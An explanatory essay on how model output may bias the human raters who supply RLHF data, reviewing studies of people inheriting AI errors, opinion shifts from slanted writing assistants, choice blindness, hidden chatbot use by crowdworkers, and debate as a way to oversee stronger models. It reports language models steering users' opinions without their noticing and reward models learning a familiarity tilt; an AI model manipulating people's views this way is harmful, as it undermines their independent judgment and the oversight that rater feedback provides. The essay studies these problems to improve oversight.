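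Researchers could extend Chanda and colleagues' design to test memory, because each doctor recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. A week later, the researchers could ask the doctors who had switched to the AI's answer what they had originally thought. A doctor who sincerely remembered giving the AI's answer from the start would have misattributed it, which researchers could confirm by checking the doctor's first recorded answer.

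## Does the influence last after the AI is gone?

Researchers can test whether an AI's influence outlasts its advice by having people work with a system, then taking it away and recording their judgments. In the main experiments of this kind, people's judgments still leaned toward the system's. But the researchers tested them within minutes, whereas a rater may not return to a topic for days or weeks.

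### Making an AI's mistakes without it

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a simple classification task with a medical story. Each picture showed a tissue sample of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the other half learned the opposite rule. After some practice, they classified a series of samples, and some of them saw an AI's recommendation above each one. The researchers had invented the AI, and its recommendations were right for every kind of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, for which they were always wrong. People working alone classified about 94% of these samples correctly.

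In the second experiment, the AI's help ended after 60 samples, and all 199 participants classified another 25 alone. In the third, 98 people worked with the AI first and then alone, while 99 did the reverse. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeats the test with an AI that instead misjudged samples with 60% dark cells. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

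| Experiment | With the AI | Alone afterwards | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, Experiment 3 (no warning) | 35% | 24% | 6% |

Practising alone first didn't protect people from the AI's influence. In the third 2023 experiment, the group that started without the AI saw its error rate rise from 7% to 37% when the AI was introduced.

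The bias also spread to samples that the AI had never judged. Some of the later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule could not classify them. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put 58% of these in the category that it had wrongly favoured, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. If raters behave the same way, a bias they pick up from a model's mistakes on one type of answer could affect their close decisions about other types.

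### Had people simply learned a rule?

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had relied on the AI may have needed time to take back control of the task. If so, their errors should have decreased as they worked alone, but in the third experiment they didn't. Alternatively, people may have learned a new criterion from the AI, such as treating samples with a slight majority of light cells as positive. This fits the results for the evenly split samples, because someone who had shifted the boundary between the categories would classify those differently too.

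People who believed the new rule was correct may have remembered that it came from the AI and thought the AI knew better.

There is some evidence against this. The participants had learned the correct rule at the start and passed a practice test on it. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI reported noticing some of its mistakes, as did 81% of participants in the third. If the two groups in the third experiment were equally observant, the 19% who noticed nothing can't explain all the errors. Even if they had misclassified every critical sample, and everyone else had made only the usual 7% of errors, the overall error rate would have been about 25%, not 33%. So some people probably repeated the mistakes of an AI they knew made mistakes, though they may still have thought it was right about those particular samples.

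The researchers didn't ask people where their later answers came from, so the experiments can't show source misattribution. A better test would be to ask people what rule they were using and who had taught it to them, then reveal which samples the AI had misjudged. People who had trusted the AI should give up its rule, while those who had misattributed the rule to the original instructions might defend it.

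Vicente and Matute also describe a case study from real medical work, in which Kwong and colleagues (2024) reported that clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after they repeatedly saw an AI's predictions. Kwong's team believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the AI was using. This suggests that experts can learn from a model without meaning to, although a case study is weak evidence about causes.

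### Human–AI feedback loops

A model trained on human judgments can exaggerate a bias in them and pass it on to the next people who use it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, produced this effect in the laboratory. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "sad" for 65% of new sets.

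The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on labels that were correct apart from a three-point tilt towards "sad", its answers had the same tilt. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it called every set sad. A network that can learn nothing else from its labels is right most often if it always gives the more common answer.

Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Their first answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they weren't merely copying it.

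People who saw answers from other humans showed no such increase, partly because those answers were less biased than the network's. The label also mattered. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "sad" answers reached only 55.3%. When they presented human answers as an AI's, the share rose from 49.0% to 54.6%.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and saw an algorithm's estimate after each of their own. One algorithm was accurate, and another overestimated by 25 points on average. With the biased algorithm, people's own average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, so they adopted only a small part of its bias. In a follow-up with more trials, people's overestimate averaged about 5 points and grew with practice. The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates, so the same kind of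 learning could help raters when the model is right.

People underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. They said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equally large effects from both. A rater who thinks a model is poor might therefore wrongly assume that it hasn't affected them.

In both of these experiments, the AI kept answering between people's judgments. A third experiment removed the AI before the final judgments. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, viewed images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and then chose again. White men appeared in 85% of the images. Participants picked white men 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards, while a control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no significant change. The participants knew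 that an AI had made the images, but nobody asked them whether they connected the images with their later choices.

Glickman and Sharot point out that adopting an AI's bias can be rational if people have reason to think the AI is better at the task. They also say that how long the effect lasts still needs to be studied. The participants' change was closer to a change of taste, like the rater's growing fondness for headings, than to a memory whose source they could mistake. Labels from a rater who had changed in this way could still favour the model.

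### Opinions from writing suggestions

Writing assistants give people sentences they can use as their own, which makes it harder to separate a person's opinion from the model's. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the assistant's side in any given sentence, although they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

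After the writing task, participants answered a survey without the assistant. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. This is a small difference (0.22 standard deviations). The assistant that was critical of social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Few people noticed the slant. Of those whose own views matched the assistant's, 10% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Although people knew which sentences the assistant had offered a few minutes earlier, only 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second thought that it had inspired or changed their argument.

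Jakesch and colleagues could not establish how the assistant changed people's opinions. It may have suggested good arguments they hadn't considered, which would be ordinary learning. Or people may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, as self-perception theory predicts. The researchers doubt that the arguments were the whole explanation, because posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence rather than gradually. This is weak evidence, since the suggestions could slant a post from the start whether or not the writer found them convincing.

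One result of the experiment is closer to source misattribution. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought of social media before taking part. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same, but the assistants shifted the answers by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers treat this as a flaw in their measure of earlier opinions, but it could mean that some people remembered a view they had just picked up as one they already held. They may also have wanted to seem consistent, or guessed their old opinion from their current one. Researchers could test this by recording people's opinions some weeks before the experiment and comparing them with what people later remember.

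Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, extended the work to subjects such as the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Their two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people, were published in Science Advances in March 2026. In a survey after the task, people's opinions had again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, three quarters of those who saw the suggestions thought they were "reasonable and balanced", and opinions moved even among people who used none of them. That makes it less likely that people simply inferred their opinions from the sentences they had accepted, although reading the suggestions could still have steered what they wrote.

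### Do warnings help?

Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on both writing projects, told Scientific American that his team had warned the writers about the AI's bias before and after the task, but that "nothing helped".

Simple deference can't easily explain this, because people who had only trusted the assistant should have trusted it less once they learned it was biased. Participants might have kept its arguments because they still found them good, even though they knew the assistant had left out the other side. Or they might have tried to correct for its influence without knowing which of their thoughts to discount.

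Warnings had mixed results in the tissue-sample task. Vicente and Matute first told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. When the students later worked alone, those told the error rate misclassified 7% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for those told the success rate and 19% for those told nothing, but these differences were not statistically significant. While the AI was still helping, the students told its error rate did better than the uninformed ones in the second half of the critical samples, and that difference was statistically significant.

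In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes worked better. Participants who read the warning made reliably fewer errors over the whole task than those who did not. At the end, when everyone worked without the AI, the warned participants misclassified about 14% of the critical samples, compared with about 28% for the others.

The third experiment used the same warning with 243 new participants. While the AI was present, the warning made almost no difference, with error rates of 32% and 35%. After the AI was gone, the error rate was 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for a group that had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over, because only the unwarned group was reliably worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably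 from each other, so the third experiment doesn't clearly confirm the second. The warnings in the first two experiments also did not reliably change how people classified the evenly split samples.

In the third experiment, participants who noticed the AI's errors estimated that about 20% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. But knowing how often a model errs doesn't tell people which of its answers to reject. For that they have to look closely at the sample, and a warning may help by prompting them to do so. This could explain why warnings worked at least sometimes in this task but not with opinions, such as views on the death penalty, which people can't settle by examining a sample.

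### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they decided a moment ago. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between pictures of faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked them to explain why they had preferred the face now in front of them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. This is called choice blindness. In later work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes, and some defended the opposite of the position they had taken.

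These false beliefs can influence later decisions. In one experiment Wu cites, people's preferences after a swap carried over into new choices between faces. In another, reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote.

Wu tested choice blindness in the kind of comparison that developers use for RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public preference dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed the worker the selected answer alone on a new page and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, Wu instead showed the rejected answer, less than a second after the choice, under a heading that identified it as the worker's selection. Workers objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers didn't object to any.

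In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A worker chose an answer about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The worker praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information".

However, the 91% of swaps that drew no objection were not all false beliefs about a choice. Wu sorted the workers' explanations by which answer they described:

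| What the worker wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substituted answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly gave a new justification for the wrong answer. The workers who described their original choice evidently remembered something about it, even if they hadn't noticed the swap. 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine described it in a questionnaire afterwards though they had never objected. Some may have noticed but not thought it worth mentioning. Language models did most of the sorting, so human checks on a sample would make the percentages more trustworthy.

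Many of the workers' preferences were probably weak. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Someone who barely preferred one answer is less likely to notice that another has replaced it. The page also hid the second answer, while professional labelling tools often keep both on the screen.

Wu argues that choice blindness makes preference data unreliable, but the workers recorded their real choices before the swap, and an ordinary labelling tool would have saved them correctly. The experiment also differs from source misattribution as it might affect raters, because the workers accepted a false report of which answer they had picked rather than mistaking a model's judgment for their own.

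The result is stronger evidence about explanations than about labels. Wu found that the justifications workers gave after unnoticed swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a reviewer could not use length or writing time to tell them apart. This matters because developers sometimes ask raters to justify their choices, and a reviewer might take a detailed justification as a sign that the rater judged independently.

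## What does this mean for RLHF data?

Raters choose between answers, edit drafts, write ideal answers, criticise a model's work and draw up grading rules. Their risk of mistaking a model's content for their own should depend on how much of it they have read, how long ago they read it and whether they reworked it. The table applies the findings of the memory experiments to each kind of data. Its last column is a prediction, because none of those experiments tested paid preference raters. A "high" risk is high compared with the other rows, and could still affect only a small share of what raters write.

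| Data | What the rater has read | Delay before judging or writing | Does the rater rework model content? | Predicted risk of misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | The answers on the screen and many earlier ones | None for those on the screen, up to weeks for the rest | Rarely | Low |
| Edited outputs | A model's draft | None while editing | Yes | Low in the edited text, higher in what the rater writes later |
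| Written demonstrations | Earlier answers on similar topics | Days to weeks | Often, if they have edited or explained such answers | High |
| Critiques and rationales | The answer, and perhaps a model's earlier critiques | Minutes to weeks | Yes | Moderate |
| Rubrics | Earlier answers, and perhaps the rater's own ideal answer | Minutes to weeks | Often | High |
| Reference labels | The item, and earlier answers on the topic | Days to weeks | Seldom for fixed categories, often for written answers | Low for fixed categories, high for written answers |

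### Comparisons and edits

In a preference comparison, the rater sees both answers and only chooses between them. The closest laboratory task is imagining and rating someone else's idea, which did not reliably lead people to claim the idea as their own. A claim the rater remembers can still affect the choice if the rater judges the answers against it, but only when the answers differ on that point. If both answers tell the story about two streams of air, believing it gives the rater no reason to prefer either one.

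Editing is closer to improving another person's idea. In one of Perfect and Stark's experiments, improving other people's ideas raised the share that participants wrongly claimed as their own from about 2% to 11%. However, the edited text is fairly safe, because the developer has the model's draft and can see which words the rater changed. The risk comes later, when the same rater writes about the topic from a blank page, remembers having worked on the explanation, and may mistake it for their own. The risk should also depend on the kind of editing, because repairing an argument takes much more of the mental work of inventing something than correcting commas does. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, AI companies want people to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured. Anyone who fixes faults in those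 areas will often have to rework the ideas.

### Writing from memory

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a project at Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of the criteria for one. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

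The ideal answers are demonstrations, which a model learns to imitate directly. A rater who has spent weeks reading model output on a topic could include a claim from that output without knowing where the claim came from. Delay should make this more likely, as it did in Hollins and colleagues' experiments. But a rater with hours to spend on an answer can look things up, and people check their memories more carefully when they have time.

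If the claim came from the model being trained, the demonstration mostly teaches the model something it already tends to write, so the developer has paid for a correction it didn't receive. If the claim came from a competitor's chatbot, the demonstration can teach the model a new error.

The list of criteria, or rubric, can do more damage because a developer can apply it to any number of answers. Suppose a rater's ideal answer about flight includes the two streams of air, and the rater writes a criterion that rewards answers that explain why the upper stream speeds up to meet the lower one. Every correct answer will lose marks under that criterion. Since the rater based the rubric on the ideal answer, comparing the two will not reveal the mistake, and a reviewer who learned the same story may approve both.

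Rubrics have become important for work that computers cannot check. As 科技迷M explains, a program can test whether code runs, but no similar test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like in their fields. Developers would also find it hardest in these fields to notice that a criterion came from a model.

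A critique calls for something new, a fault that the rater has found. Since trust in a source increased plagiarism on the generate-new task, raters who thought a model's critiques were good might reuse its objections and overlook the kinds of fault it never mentions. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily critique ChatGPT's replies for flattery, among other things. A rater who learned what flattery looks like from a model that misses its subtler forms could miss them too.

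A rater's rationale for a choice may not show where the choice came from. Workers in Wu's study sometimes gave detailed reasons for answers they had not chosen, and a rater could do the same for an opinion they had absorbed from elsewhere.

The risks of reference labels depend on their form. A rater who picks "supported" or "not supported" beside a source text has little to recall, while a rater who writes a reference answer may draw on anything they have read. Errors in either form matter more than errors in a single preference because developers use reference labels to measure a model's mistakes. Labels that follow a model's suggestions can inflate that model's score.

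A small number of independent labels can be very valuable. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. With 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers would have reported an effect that wasn't there about 10% of the time. Adding model labels without a statistical correction raised the rate to 30 to 40%. But the comparison treats the original human labels as correct. A hundred labels from people who had absorbed the model's errors would not give the same protection.

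### Is rating alone really safe?

The prediction that rating carries little risk and reworking carries more is based mainly on experiments in which people improved ideas and on Zindulka and colleagues' experiment with chatbot users. There are reasons to doubt that it applies directly to raters.

Many raters do more than choose the better answer. Someone who compares two proofs has to follow each step, and may work out how to fix a mistake before deciding which is better. The developer records only the choice, but the rater may remember the task as an editor would. Rating tone or instruction-following, which was part of another Mercor project that 科技迷M describes, should involve much less of this extra work.

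Raters also read far more answers than they edit, so even a low risk for each answer they read could add up to a high total. At the rates in Perfect and Stark's experiment, a person who read 40 ideas and improved one would, on average, claim as their own 0.8 of the ideas they had only read and 0.11 of the one they had improved. This calculation almost certainly exaggerates the risk from reading, because the students had only 64 ideas to remember, whereas a rater will forget most of a week's answers.

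Finally, raters who give an answer a high mark might be more likely to come up with it again later and think it is new. High marks supposedly from judges had this effect in one of Perfect and Stark's experiments, but the effect of a rater's own mark is unknown.

The prediction therefore seems sounder for rating itself than for whatever a rater does afterwards. The order of tasks may matter as much as their type. Katya, the Mercor worker in 科技迷M's article, wrote ideal answers first and moved to rating conversations when that project ended. This order is safer because nothing she read while rating could have entered the answers she had already written.

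A direct test would randomly assign paid raters to compare, edit or never see a set of answers containing distinctive false claims. A week later, all of them would write reference answers on the same topics and say where each fact came from. If the prediction is right, the raters who edited answers should include many more of the false claims than those who compared them, and those who compared them only slightly more than those who never saw them. The studies of paid workers described here measured labels, preferences or pasted text, not where raters thought their facts came from.

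### Chatbots behind supposedly human work

Some workers contaminate data knowingly. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published the first estimate to attract wide attention, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Then they trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed. It labelled between 33% and 46% of the workers' 46 summaries as synthetic, depending on the threshold used. With so few summaries, the true figure could have been much lower or higher, but keystroke records supported the result. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

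Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, and estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model for the same task. The summaries that the classifier judged synthetic were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the important keywords (40% against 31%), so a developer who checked only quality would have preferred them.

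More recent estimates vary widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave 250 people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use when someone copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted once for every open question, or admitted it. By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. Each group had only about 50 people, and two fifths of those on Mechanical Turk came from closely related internet addresses, so some may have worked together. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes another study on Prolific, in which 45% of participants showed signs that suggest AI use but cannot confirm it.

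These participants were writing summaries or answering surveys, and their rates of AI use may not apply to professional raters, who have more to lose. But professional raters use AI too. Cox spoke to contractors working for OpenAI who had seen colleagues lose their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Another had used AI and shared what they presented as their own termination letter. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, reports that a New Scientist investigation also found that many people who train advanced models use chatbots for their tasks against company rules. None of these reports gives a reliable rate for preference data.

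Using a chatbot for one task could also lead to misattribution in the next. A worker who rewrites the chatbot's answer to avoid detection has done the kind of reworking that makes people claim others' ideas, and may later remember the content as their own. Measures against pasting could therefore increase misattribution if they lead people to read and retype answers. This would need testing, because retyping word for word might take no more thought than reading aloud, which did not increase claiming errors in Elliman's experiment.

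### What suppliers do about it

Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. Some OpenAI projects employ contractors to review other contractors' work. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, these reviewers may not use AI or automatic detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. They also may not tell a worker why they suspect AI, since that would help the worker hide it. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern, looking for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusually quick work.

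Other suppliers may have been less consistent. Infrapink reposted on a forum an article, with no named source, in which a former team leader at the training platform Outlier says managers wavered between tolerating chatbots and banning them. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that a program took of workers' desktops at random moments. Another worker says that only careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs.

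Speed may be a poor sign as well. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 64% of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written responses in their own data mentioned unusually fast work as a clue. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster.

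Asking people not to use AI can help. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in the group they had asked to avoid it. Veselovsky and colleagues cut estimated use from 28% to 16% by combining a direct request with an obstacle, such as showing the text as an image. Asking only for a summary "in your own words" made no reliable difference. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies.

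More than half of those 44 researchers excluded suspect responses and about a quarter kept them with a label, but six kept them without any special treatment. Anyone who later used those six datasets could not tell which responses came from a model.

All of these measures target workers who knowingly use a language model. A rater who obeys the ban still reads model output all day as part of the job. If they later restate a model's claim in their own words, there is no pasted text, chatbot in the screenshot or suspicious punctuation to detect. Asking them would not help either, because someone who has misattributed a claim does not know it came from a model. Even among the 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught with their strictest test, who presumably knew they had used a language model, only 11 admitted it.

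### When five raters share a model's errors

Developers often collect several judgments of the same item and take the majority, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their three-out-of-five rule. Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time.

Now suppose each rater adopts the model's answer on a random 40% of items and judges the rest independently. The model is right 80% of the time. A rater's chance of being right rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% when the model is right and falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% when it is wrong. The table shows the effect on the majority at this adoption rate and two lower ones.

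| Items on which each rater adopts the model's answer | Majority right, all items | Majority right where the model is right | Majority right where the model is wrong | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 58% |
| 10% | 85% | 87% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 85% | 91% | 61% | 61% |
| 40% | 84% | 96% | 35% | 67% |

At 40%, the overall accuracy of the majority is almost unchanged, and each rater's accuracy has risen from 70% to 74%. Raters also agree more often. Every figure that a developer would normally check is the same or better, but the raters now catch about a third of the model's errors instead of five in six.

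Hiring more raters can make this worse. A majority of 25 independent raters would be right 98% of the time. If each rater instead adopts the model's answer on 40% of items, the majority would be right only 21% of the time where the model is wrong, down from 35% with five raters. With enough raters, the majority would almost always pick the model's wrong answer. This happens whenever each rater is less than 50% accurate on the items the model gets wrong, which in this example means adopting the model's answer on more than about 29% of items. At lower adoption rates, enough raters will outvote the error.

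The rates in this example are invented, and nobody has shown that forgotten sources alone could produce a rate close to 40%. The arithmetic is the same if raters adopt answers through deference, anchoring or secret chatbot use, and in practice the effects of these causes would add up. The example also assumes that the items the model gets wrong are no harder for raters than other items. If raters and the model tend to get the same items wrong, the raters' majority answer will be less accurate on those items even if the model hasn't influenced them.

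### The effective number of raters

Statisticians describe the cost of shared errors with an effective number of raters. If n raters' errors all have correlation r with one another, then averaging their ratings reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For five raters, this gives an effective number of 3.6 when the correlation r is 0.1 and 1.5 when r is 0.6. Adding raters helps less and less because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 when r is 0.6.

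In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI safety measures. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai point out that human feedback, one of the methods they examine, assumes raters can recognise good performance.

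The effective number can understate the problem, however, because it measures only how raters' errors correlate with one another, while the damage comes from their correlation with the model's errors. In the majority-vote example with 40% adoption, the correlation between two raters' errors is only about 0.13, so the five raters are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. Five raters who had all misread an instruction might have the same correlation, and so the same effective number, but still catch most of the errors the model makes for other reasons.

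### How a reward model learns a shared tilt

A reward model cannot separate what raters think is good from what merely seems familiar to them. To see why, let q be an answer's quality as independent raters would judge it. Let f be 1 if the answer repeats a model claim that the raters half remember, and 0 if it doesn't. If familiarity adds an amount t to an answer's appeal, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

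P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[q(A) − q(B) + t × (f(A) − f(B))]))

This is the usual preference model with q(A) + t × f(A) in place of the reward r(A). A reward model that fits the choices perfectly will therefore learn quality plus the tilt and count both as quality.

Suppose a correct answer about wings scores 0.3 higher in quality than the wrong answer about the two streams of air. Independent raters would choose the correct answer 57% of the time. If familiarity adds 0.4 to the wrong answer's score, it comes out 0.1 ahead, so raters choose the correct answer only 47.5% of the time and the reward model ranks the wrong one higher.

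Training can turn this slight preference into a strong one. When developers adjust the language model to earn high rewards, the ideal result under the usual penalty for straying from the original model is:

New odds of A over B = original odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, training on independent ratings would multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 20. With the tilt, training would instead multiply the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by 2.7. Real training does not reach this ideal exactly, but the calculation shows how a few percentage points in raters' choices can change what users read.

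More data would not solve the problem. With a hundred comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a developer could hardly tell 47.5% from 57%. With ten thousand, it falls to half a point, and the developer would be almost certain of the wrong figure. Agreement between raters would not reveal the tilt either, because it is about 50% with the tilt and 51% without it, and a stronger tilt would increase it. Testing the reward model on new choices by the same raters would favour a model that had learned the tilt, because it would predict those choices better. The developer could detect the tilt only by comparing these raters with others who had not read the claim.

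If both answers repeat the claim, f(A) − f(B) is zero and familiarity does no harm. Developers usually compare answers from the same family of models, so both will contain much of what raters find familiar. The tilt matters when only one answer repeats the claim, for instance because a newer version of the model has corrected the mistake, or when a developer compares a familiar model with a rival or with human writing.

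Developers who do look at rater agreement may learn less from it than they expect. Baumann and colleagues found that human agreement on a task did not predict the risk of drawing false conclusions from a model's labels. Some developers do not select raters for agreement. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes an early Anthropic paper whose researchers did not filter workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found most major RLHF papers did not report agreement.

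### Noise, fatigue and unclear instructions

Misattribution may be a minor problem compared with the ordinary faults of rating work. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed by as much as 1.69 points on five-point scales. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where errors are most dangerous. These disagreements reflected different clinical philosophies, which the psychiatrists presumably did not get from a model.

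Working conditions could also matter more. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report based on a survey of US data workers, covers unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. It found that more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated time thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a report about a rater of Google's AI products who had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. One contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

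Random choices can reduce overall accuracy more than contamination does. If a fifth of the judgments in the majority-vote example were random, each rater would be right 66% of the time and the majority 78%, compared with 84% in the example with 40% adoption. But random errors are equally likely whether the model is right or wrong, and adding raters reduces their effect on the majority. With 25 raters, the majority would be right 95% of the time. Noise is therefore the larger problem for average label quality, though contamination interferes more with finding the model's mistakes.

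The two problems are also connected. When a rule is unclear, raters use their own standard, which they might have picked up from a model. Tired or hurried raters may be less likely to remember where they got it. Longer task times and clearer instructions would therefore be a sensible first expense for most preference data, since they should reduce noise even if misattribution turns out to be rare. They would help less with a rubric or reference answer written by someone who has spent weeks editing a model's explanations, because careful thought does not reliably help people recognize that an idea they remember working on was not originally theirs.

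## Can a debate judge stay independent of the debaters?

Raters can't compare two answers reliably if the subject is beyond them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models debate a question by taking turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

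In theory, debate lets a judge settle much harder questions than they could by checking answers directly. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can decide any question in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who can force a win in certain games. Judging answers directly covers only NP, the questions whose answers come with a proof that the judge can check quickly. Debate goes further because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one point, which is all the judge checks. Even in a successful debate, the judge accepts many other claims that nobody has checked, on the grounds that an opponent would have attacked any weak ones.

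A debate is supposed to change the judge's mind, so a judge can't be free of the debaters' influence. But the judge can keep track of who made each claim and whether anyone verified it, and then discount a claim if its source later proves unreliable. This doesn't protect against errors that the debaters share. Experimenters often use two copies of one model as the debaters, and neither copy is likely to challenge a false belief that both hold.

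### Experiments with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first evidence that debate helps people on a realistic task. The 19 participants, mostly student debaters from New York University, argued and judged questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software highlighted as verbatim. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

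The following year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. In both studies the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, so part of the benefit came from the evidence they passed on.

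More recent experiments use judges who already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims about the disease, including claims about how well cloth masks work, while two copies of GPT-4o argued and answered their questions.

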